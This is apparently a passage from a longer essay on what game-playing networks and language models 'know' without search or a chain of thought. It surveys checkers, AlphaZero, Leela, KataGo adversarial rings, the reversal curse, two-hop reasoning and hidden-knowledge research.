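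Rubery says the ending usually looks easy because human defenders don't know how to make it difficult. The methods Browne had learned worked against the defences people normally chose. Belle looked up the moves that held out longest, and some of these took the rook far from its king, which human players had learned to avoid. Browne had learned few patterns for the positions that followed, so he had to work out his moves at the board, and the first time he was too slow.

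Before he played Belle, Browne knew which side should win, as a reader of Nash's proof knows who should win at Hex. He also knew how to win against most people. Studying between the games taught him enough to beat Belle, although he was working from the same rules as before. But he still hadn't learned what was in the table. With perfect play, the side with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate, and Browne took 50.

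## What game-playing networks keep when their search is switched off

Programmers can switch off a game-playing program's search and see how well it plays with only what it has stored. Psychologists can only estimate how much of a grandmaster's skill is recognition, because they can limit her time but can't stop her from calculating.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that improved with practice. It looked a few moves ahead and used a formula to score the positions it reached. In the first experiments, the formula added up four features of a position, mainly how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. The program then worked back from these scores to a score for the current position, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with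 the lowest.

Samuel's first method of learning was to store the positions that came up in play, along with these scores. Suppose the program looks three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and reaches a position it has already stored. It can use the stored score instead of the formula. Since that score came from a search three moves deep, the program in effect looks six moves ahead along that line. It then stores the improved score for the current position, and a later search that reaches this position can in effect look nine moves ahead.

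The stored scores caused an unexpected problem in the endgame. Two kings nearly always beat one, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move seemed to win and the scores didn't favor moves that made progress. Samuel solved this by having the program reduce a score slightly for each move back it was carried, so that quicker wins scored higher. To save space, the program also deleted positions it hadn't used for a long time.

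After many games, the store held about 53,000 positions. The program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice. In Dietterich's terms, storing these positions is speed-up learning, because with more time the program could have worked out every stored score from the rules and the formula.

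Samuel's second method changed the scoring formula. After each of its moves, the program compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score a search gave the current one. If the search's score was higher, the program tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in the earlier position's favour. The formula used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and the program replaced those that didn't seem to help. Samuel wanted the formula to predict what the search would find. If it could do this perfectly, he wrote, the program would in effect always be looking ahead to the end of the game. The formula also scored positions the program had never met, though those scores could be wrong.

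### How AlphaZero turns search into a first impression

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, took Samuel's second idea much further in 2017, and AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Both use a neural network in place of the formula. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero began with a network that knew nothing about Go and played completely at random. Training repeats these steps:

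1. In each position, the program explores one line of play after another. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move along the line.
2. After several hundred lines, the program counts how often it has tried each move in the current position, and uses these counts to choose the move it plays.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won.
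4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to each move's share of the tries, and its estimate moves closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

At each point in a line, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. The program therefore starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability. As n grows, the second term shrinks, so a move that keeps turning out badly loses its early advantage.

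Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The program explores 800 lines and finds that the second move is better than it looked, so it tries the moves 160, 600 and 40 times. The targets for training are then 20, 75 and 5 per cent. If π is a move's target and p is the network's probability for it, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

sum of π × log₂(1/p)

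The cross-entropy is about 1.62 bits at first, and would fall to a minimum of 0.99 if the network's probabilities matched the targets. In the next similar position, the network should favour the second move immediately, and the search can use its 800 lines to look for a better one.

The search can improve on the network that guides it because mistakes often become obvious a few moves later, and because some lines of play reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. Samuel relied on the same effect, noting that a scoring formula matters less the further ahead the program looks.

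A network that judges positions well before searching also needs to search much less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading chess program it beat.

DeepMind also measured how well AlphaGo Zero's network played without any search, by always choosing the move with the highest probability. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full system was rated 5,185. The Elo formula predicts that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But the network was almost as strong as the original AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

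### Chess without search

A network can also learn from another program's search. Training a network to immediately give an answer that another process reached through longer computation is called *distillation*. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried this with Stockfish. They took 530 million positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these estimates. The network chooses a move by rating every legal one and picking the best.

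Ruoss and colleagues compared this network with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. In the table, "best next position" means the network estimates who is winning after each legal move, and "search" means 400 lines of play per move.

| Program | How it chose a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | most probable move | 1,777 | 56.1% |
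| AlphaZero | best next position | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | most probable move | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | best next position | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | best-rated move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | search, a twentieth of a second per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The ratings come from games between the programs. Comparisons between different programs are rough, because their training differed and some could see earlier moves. Comparing each program with and without search is more reliable. Search adds several hundred rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela.

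The new network can't have solved most of the puzzles by remembering them, since only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings may differ because people usually resign lost games, people and programs rarely play each other, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

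The network also had trouble finishing games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, so it didn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any, much as Samuel's program might have done with its two kings. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish to choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked completely winning, so their program did use search in those positions. The network also couldn't detect draws by repetition, because its input included only the current position.

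Leela's developers have since built stronger networks, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that those of similar size beat theirs with less computing. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, shows that one of these networks can recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break down, and find the only move that holds the draw. Fortresses are hard for search because the attacker can keep trying new moves for a long time without making progress, so the network's evaluation without search can sometimes be better than a long calculation. But Leela still normally plays with search (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

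### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

A network that solves new puzzles without search may have learned many patterns. For instance, it might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, without working out what happens next. Or it may have learned to follow a line of play internally, in which case switching off the program's search doesn't remove all the look-ahead.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that Leela's network looks ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to name the knight move, but if it looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should affect whether it finds that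 move.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal values for a single square with those from the changed position. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the third move of the solution would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also tested the 61 other squares that were neither where the first move lands nor where they had altered the position. The largest reduction among these squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

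They also found that a connection in one part of layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the strength of this connection to zero, which changes one number out of about 1.5 million similar ones, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small program, called a *probe*, to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. The probe identified the correct landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

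The probe alone would show only that the information is there, but the other two experiments show that the network uses it. These experiments don't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though this varied a lot between positions.

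People can also use a probe to find out what a network knows. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from the European research project REINS, claimed that we could find out what AlphaGo knew only by playing against it. That is no longer true of programs like it, even if they still can't explain their moves as a human player can.

### Answers that the network finds and then drops

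Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network can work out the right move and still choose another. They read off the network's preferred move after each layer and found that the correct move often ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last. They collected 8,648 of these positions, which they call "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half end in checkmate. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead seemed to work much as usual, although a probe predicted the third move correctly at most 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

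Most of the forgotten solutions involve giving up a piece, and in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before, but failed 129 that it had solved.

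The network's estimates of who is winning were much more accurate than its choice of moves. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, its estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. An access table like Elga and Rayo's would list the answer as available for judging a position but not for choosing a move.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on these puzzles. On average, 93 per cent of its tries went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have received the right answer as its target. Most of them probably never came up, so the network had to rely on what it had learned from other positions, where safe moves are usually better. With enough search, the full program finds the moves that the network misses.

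### Rings on the Go board

Search doesn't always correct a network's mistakes. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program that finds weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo build a *cyclic group*, which forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

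The adversary could win even when KataGo explored ten million lines per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The rules determine whether a ring can escape capture. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the shapes inside the rings as easy for a human to handle. A player who has never studied such positions can count the empty points around the ring and see that it is in danger.

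Extra search probably helps so little because the search depends on the network. If the network rates the ring as safe in one position after another, a longer search mostly repeats the same mistake. The rules would correct the mistake if a line of play reached the capture, but the search explores few lines with moves to which the network gives a low probability.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding cyclic positions to its training. The December 2023 version, exploring 4,096 lines per move, still lost 65 per cent of its games to a retrained adversary. In February 2024, KataGo's main developer added positions from this attack and another new one. A further adversary, which used bigger, oblong rings, then won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo exploring 65,536 lines per move. The extra training did help, because the attacks won less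 often than they had against the original program.

Changing the shape of the ring tests KataGo much as Logan and Klapp tested people by changing the letters in alphabet arithmetic. If KataGo had learned a general method for telling whether a ring is safe, a ring of a different shape should not have caused so much trouble. It seems instead to have learned about the kinds of ring in its training positions and similar ones.

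### Where AlphaZero fits in Dietterich's taxonomy

AlphaZero seems to belong with LEX, the program that got faster at finding integrals, because AlphaZero's training targets all come from games and searches it carries out itself. By the closure axiom, it knew how to play perfectly before its first game, so training could only make it faster.

AlphaZero's training treats the winner of each game as a good guide to who was winning, and the move that the search tried most often as a good guide to the best move. The program hasn't proved either from the rules. The rules determine who won each game, but a player can win from a lost position if her opponent makes a mistake, and the move that the search tried most often isn't always the best.

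Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, found a similar inference in LEX2, a later version of LEX. LEX2 finds the integral of 5x² by first moving the 5 outside the integral. It can prove that the same step works for any constant multiplied by a power of x, except x⁻¹. From this it forms the rule that moving the constant outside is the *best* first step for all such problems. The rule is wrong for 0x⁴, where it is better to multiply by the zero first, leaving nothing to integrate. Because LEX2 had shown only that the step works, Flann and Dietterich count the rule as an inductive leap, although the program formed it from a correct theory and its own search.

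AlphaZero's network also generalizes when it rates a position that the search has never examined. Suppose a beginner plays the stone game with moves of one, three or four stones. She correctly works out that the only lost piles from one to eight stones are two and seven. She might conclude that lost piles come every five stones, so the next is 12. That conclusion is false, even though the results she drew it from follow from the rules, because a player with 12 stones can win by taking three and leaving nine, which is also a lost pile.

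Defenders of closure could describe the network as a compressed copy of the search results that sometimes returns the wrong one, but that description fits Samuel's stored positions better than it fits AlphaZero. Samuel's store had no score for a position that wasn't in it. Ruoss and colleagues' network solved 95 per cent of its puzzles, and it must have generalised from other positions to do so, because nearly all of the puzzles were missing from its training data.

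The network's mistakes also create a problem for the closure axiom. KataGo has the rules of Go, which imply that certain rings are lost, so by the axiom it believes they are lost. If we also say it believes these rings are safe, its beliefs contradict each other. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the axiom would have KataGo believe every statement about Go and its opposite. Defenders could reply that KataGo doesn't really believe the rings are safe, but that would be odd, because it keeps losing games by playing as if they were.

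It would be better to divide the program in two, as Dietterich divided the grandmaster. One part has the rules and the search, which don't change during training. With unlimited time, this part would compute that the ring is lost. The other part, the network, starts with random weights and ends up giving useful answers about positions it wasn't trained on, so it learns inductively. This division is less arbitrary than it was for the grandmaster, because programmers can run the network alone and measure what it has gained.

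Some of what the network has learned is false, so it isn't knowledge. Anyone who takes up Filan's challenge to know everything that KataGo knows about Go can leave out its mistaken evaluation of rings. Valiant's stricter standard for inductive learning allows for such gaps, since it requires the learner to be right about most cases of the kind it learned from. Rings of this sort are probably rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so a network could meet the standard for those games and still misjudge nearly every ring. Such a network would still be vulnerable to an opponent who builds a ring on purpose.

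## What language models answer at once and what they must work out

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. If you ask one for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it might write that Stevie Wonder sang the song and then name his mother. Language models have no separate search that a programmer can switch off, but you can remove the written step by telling the model to reply with only a name. Researchers compare answers given with and without this step to find out which ones a model has ready and which it has to work out.

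### A fixed number of layers

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Most current models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced for each token, combines information from different places in the text, and passes the result up. The top layer's numbers for the last token give a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and goes through them once per token, whether the question is easy or hard.

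A longer question gives each layer more work to do in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence. Suppose a model tried to solve the stone game for a pile of 1,000 by working up from the smallest pile. Each result depends on earlier ones, so this method takes hundreds of sequential steps, far more than 32 layers are likely to manage. If the model writes down each result, it can use that result as part of the text on its next pass through the layers. The rule about multiples of four needs only the last two digits of the pile's size, so it could fit into a single pass.

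*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer without a chain of thought can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit of simple components can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. A chain of thought lets a transformer solve more problems. But the paper notes that it isn't clear how much the limit matters in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

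### Learning a fact in one direction

Language models miss some answers that follow in one short step from what they have learned. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a statement like this in one order and be unable to use it in the other.

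They invented people, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington, so that the models couldn't already have been trained on the facts. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on 30 facts stated with the name first and 30 stated with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The table shows how often GPT-3 answered new questions correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
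|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better. Adding more facts did not help, and neither did including other facts in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern.

Berglund and colleagues saw something similar with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 per cent of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time, even when one correct reply in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is less certain, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

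The effect depends on the training method. A model that learns only by predicting the next token practises going from "Tereshkova" to "first woman in space", but not back. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. On one reversal test, GLM got about 80 per cent right and Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

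Later models have less trouble with ordinary facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on facts from Wikipedia that it could reproduce in their original context. Without a chain of thought, it recalled 82.9 per cent of them when the question followed the order of the article and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. In a multiple-choice test, none of the 13 models studied did noticeably worse on reversed questions, and nine did better. So the models could recognise the answers to reversed questions but had trouble producing them.

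GPT-3's failure is a problem for the view that a system knows whatever it can derive in a few steps. The reversed statement follows in one step, and models make that step easily if the original sentence is in the prompt. A defender of this bounded view can still deny that GPT-3 knew the reversed fact, but only by considering what the model's own procedure produces, as Halpern and colleagues do, instead of the length of the derivation. On the closure view, GPT-3 knew the fact in both directions. Someone who counts only explicit answers has to decide whether a sentence and its reversal are one stored fact or two. Elga and Rayo's access tables describe the case most naturally, as one in which GPT-3, like Jack with his neighbour's name, had information that it could retrieve in only one direction.

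### Joining two facts

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model needs to know that the singer is Stevie Wonder and who his mother is. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Meta's LLaMA-2 models combine such facts without writing out any steps. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds.

Researchers tested whether a model identifies the singer by measuring how strongly its internal numbers pointed towards the name "Stevie" when the prompt was about "Superstition" and when it was about "Thriller", which somebody else sang. The prompt with the right song produced the stronger signal in about 70 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. They then tested whether the model uses the singer's identity by artificially strengthening the signal and checking whether the final answer moved closer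 to the one the model gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60 per cent of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent, against 25 by chance.

The results varied widely around these averages. For up to 23 per cent of the kinds of question, both effects occurred in more than 80 per cent of prompts. Larger models were clearly better at identifying the singer, but hardly any better at using his identity.

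One possible reason is that a model runs its layers in a fixed order. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models first identify the linking person or thing, then use it to answer the rest of the question. If a model identifies Stevie Wonder only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that store facts about his mother.

Correct answers don't prove that a model has joined two facts, because the training text may already contain the combined fact. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of facts. In one set, for example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on all the separate facts. For 450 of the sets, the training also included questions that combined the facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and answers both with and without written steps. They then tested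 the models on such questions about the other 243 sets.

All the models did well with a chain of thought, but without one they did no better than chance, even though they could answer questions about each separate fact. Balesni and colleagues next tried training Llama 3 so that its lower layers learned who was married to whom and its higher layers learned who was born where, but this didn't help either. If the order of the layers had been the only problem, the model should have answered about half the questions even before this change, since facts stored at random would be in the right order half the time.

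The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when one of the facts was real. For example, Llama 3 learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. It recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, but answered roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. So models can combine facts they learned separately, but Llama 3 often failed to do so even when it could recall both.

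Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, may have found the reason. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on made-up facts. Some of these facts also appeared in training questions that combined two of them, while the rest appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new combined questions, but only if its training had included other combined questions that used the fact needed for the final step. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, however long the training lasted.

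The model worked out the link correctly by the fifth layer, and the difference lay in the layers above. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it has already found the answer by the fifth layer. The upper layers only have to convert that answer into a word, so they aren't trained to look up the fact themselves. But in a combined question, the upper layers have to take the link and look up something about it. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their adjustable numbers with the bottom four and passed the text through the same layers twice. The model could then look up the same facts on the second pass as on the first, and it could answer all the kinds of combined question it had failed on before.

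On the closure view, Balesni and colleagues' models knew where Russ's spouse was born as soon as they learned the two separate facts. Someone who counts only explicit answers would say the models didn't know until they wrote the answer down. If knowing depends on how quickly they can answer, they knew only if they are allowed enough time to write one sentence. Stalnaker could say that the two facts were in separate fragments, which would fit the finding that the models combined facts more easily when both had appeared in the same place.

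### Which questions need written steps

An experiment with two facts about invented people is well controlled, but we learn little from it about ordinary tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on five standard question sets, with and without a chain of thought. The table gives the results for one of the models, the small Qwen-7B.

| Task | Immediate answer | After a chain of thought |
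|---|---|---|
| School word problems in maths (GSM8K) | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 74.4% | 45.7% |

With a chain of thought, all three models gained between 54 and 68 percentage points on the two sets of maths problems, and less than five points on the general and science questions. Results varied most on programming, where a chain of thought lowered Qwen-7B's score by nearly 29 points but raised the other two models' scores by 9 and 23. The comparison is also less clear for programming, because even an "immediate" answer is a whole program. The model can use the lines it has already written to work out the next ones, so it isn't limited to a single pass through its layers.

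A model must be capable enough to benefit from writing out its steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on logical deduction puzzles. The larger model's accuracy rose from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent when it wrote out its steps, while the smaller model's stayed at about 62. Written steps made little difference to the larger model on questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, where it got 87.4 per cent right without them and 87.8 with them.

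A model that writes several sentences of reasoning and then says "yes" may also have reached that answer before it wrote the first word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests this by changing a model's internal numbers in the direction of "yes" while it writes. On a question about sport, this reversed the final answer, and the model supported the new answer with the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. A chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model needed to derive its answer, and someone who counts only explicit answers can't assume that a model had yet to reach an answer because it wrote out steps first.

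Ho's proposal to state how long an agent needs to reach an answer works well for the maths problems if we count tokens instead of seconds. Qwen-7B knows about a fifth of the answers at once and most of them within the length of a short explanation. This description seems more useful than a single verdict on whether the model knows the answers, though it doesn't settle where knowledge stops.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

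As expected, written steps help with maths problems, because these need derivation. More surprisingly, models sometimes fail to give a fact they have stored, even though it needs no derivation.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by asking how well a model ranks possible answers. For a given question, they take every pair that consists of one correct and one wrong answer, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

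K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability that it will produce the answer, or that it will output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score can also use the numbers inside the network. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on other questions to get their internal scores, much like the probe that was used to read Leela's third move. They define a model as having *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than any external score does.

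One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about one per cent. Of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to produce them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

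Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In nine per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe can only recognise such an answer among candidates that somebody supplies, whereas the extractor that cryptographers use gets a secret out of a machine. The models' usual way of answering was right 21.2 per cent of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7 per cent. It would have been 32 per cent if someone had added the correct answer to the list whenever the model's attempts had missed it.

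We could also ask whether the knowledge belongs to the model or to the probe. The probe wasn't trained on the facts it was tested on, so it can't have learned them in training. But the model can't use the probe when it answers. The network seems to contain the information, and the researchers could use it for something the model couldn't.

Calderon and colleagues studied much larger models, whose internal numbers they couldn't see. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. They said it *knew* the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the article, two in each direction, getting each right more than half the time.

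By this test, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. They had the most difficulty with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least popular. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of those from the most popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least popular.

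When models designed to use a chain of thought did so, they recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The chain of thought helped with at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. If the models had mainly been inferring answers from other facts, or guessing more often, the benefit should have depended less on whether they had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, which you can sometimes find by thinking of something related.

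### How thinking can help with recall

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked how a chain of thought can help when there is nothing to derive. They tested models that can answer with or without one, mostly on questions that need a single fact. A small group of questions needed several steps, but the chain of thought helped no more on those than on the rest.

Part of the benefit came from the extra passes through the layers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. This raised the share of questions the model answered correctly at the first attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the length mattered. But on the first set the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens,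 and the filler never helped as much as a real chain of thought.

The rest of the benefit came from what the model wrote. Without a chain of thought, Gemini couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. With one, it listed the kings in order and got the right answer. When the researchers removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the model only the remaining facts, it could name the tenth king immediately. Meaningless text of similar length didn't work. Such lists of facts generally recovered most of the benefit of a full chain of thought.

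The model supplies these facts itself, so they can also be false and mislead it. On one set of questions, Gemini's final answer was correct 71.1 per cent of the time when every fact in its chain of thought was true, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

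Models don't always make the best use of this method. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled trivia better when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for maths or programming. Further training could teach them to search their memory better.

These results reverse the usual order of the four views. Under the strict view, normally the least generous, the strongest models know nearly every fact on Calderon and colleagues' list, because they had stored the facts and didn't need to derive them. The bounded view is harder to satisfy, because the models needed extra computation to produce many of those facts and couldn't produce some even then. Its defenders usually think of that computation as deduction, but a model that repeatedly writes "Let me think" isn't visibly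 deducing anything. They would have to count the computation needed to find a fact as well as to derive it. On Elga and Rayo's view, a model can know where Oasis first played for the purpose of completing an article but not for answering a quiz.

### Recalling or computing a sum

When a model answers an addition problem quickly, it can be hard to tell whether it recalled the sum or computed it. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could easily store all the sums, much as Chen and Campbell think adults store the smallest ones. But it could also compute each sum in a single pass through its layers.

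You can find all the carries in an addition at once, whereas in the slower method that children learn at school, each column has to wait for the carry from the one on its right. A column produces a carry if its two digits add up to ten or more, and passes one on if they add up to nine. So a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between adds up to nine. A network can check this for all the columns in parallel, so longer numbers don't need more layers. In 36 + 59, the units add up to 15 and produce a carry, so the tens come to 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 and the answer is 95.

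A model could also add two numbers by combining two partial answers. If it estimates that the sum is in the nineties, and computes that the last digit is five because the numbers end in six and nine, the answer must be 95. It would have neither recalled the sum nor followed a general method for adding. It would start to make mistakes if its estimates became less exact for longer numbers.

Longer numbers are therefore a better test than speed, as new letters were in Logan and Klapp's alphabet arithmetic. There are about 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any model to store, but a model that relies on the column method should still add them correctly. Dziri and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found that transformers did worse on some multi-step problems as the problems became more complex. If a model's addition also got worse as the numbers grew longer, the model would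 probably be relying on something other than the column method.

If such a model has the rules of arithmetic, someone who accepts closure would say it knows every sum, including those it gets wrong. Someone who accepts a bound would say it knows the sums it reliably gets right. The strict view gives the least satisfying answer for a model that combines two partial answers. The model has stored facts about last digits and rough sizes, but not that 36 and 59 make 95, so it would come to know this anew each time someone asked.

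### Training a model to skip the steps

Developers can also use distillation to train a model to give immediately an answer that it used to reach through a chain of thought. The chain of thought plays the role that search plays for AlphaZero. In the simplest version, developers collect the answers that a model gives after a chain of thought and train it to give them without one. Balesni and colleagues describe a more gradual method as particularly successful. In that method, Deng and colleagues started with written solutions to arithmetic problems and removed more and more steps during training, until only a small part of the text remained.

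If the written steps are removed gradually, the model can learn to do each missing step internally while it still writes out the later ones. But when each step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do internally. Balesni and colleagues point out that arithmetic may be unusually favourable, because a network can sometimes do parts of a calculation in parallel, such as the carries in addition. On a problem that allows no such shortcut, a model with too few layers for the chain of steps will have to write some of them out again or risk a wrong answer.

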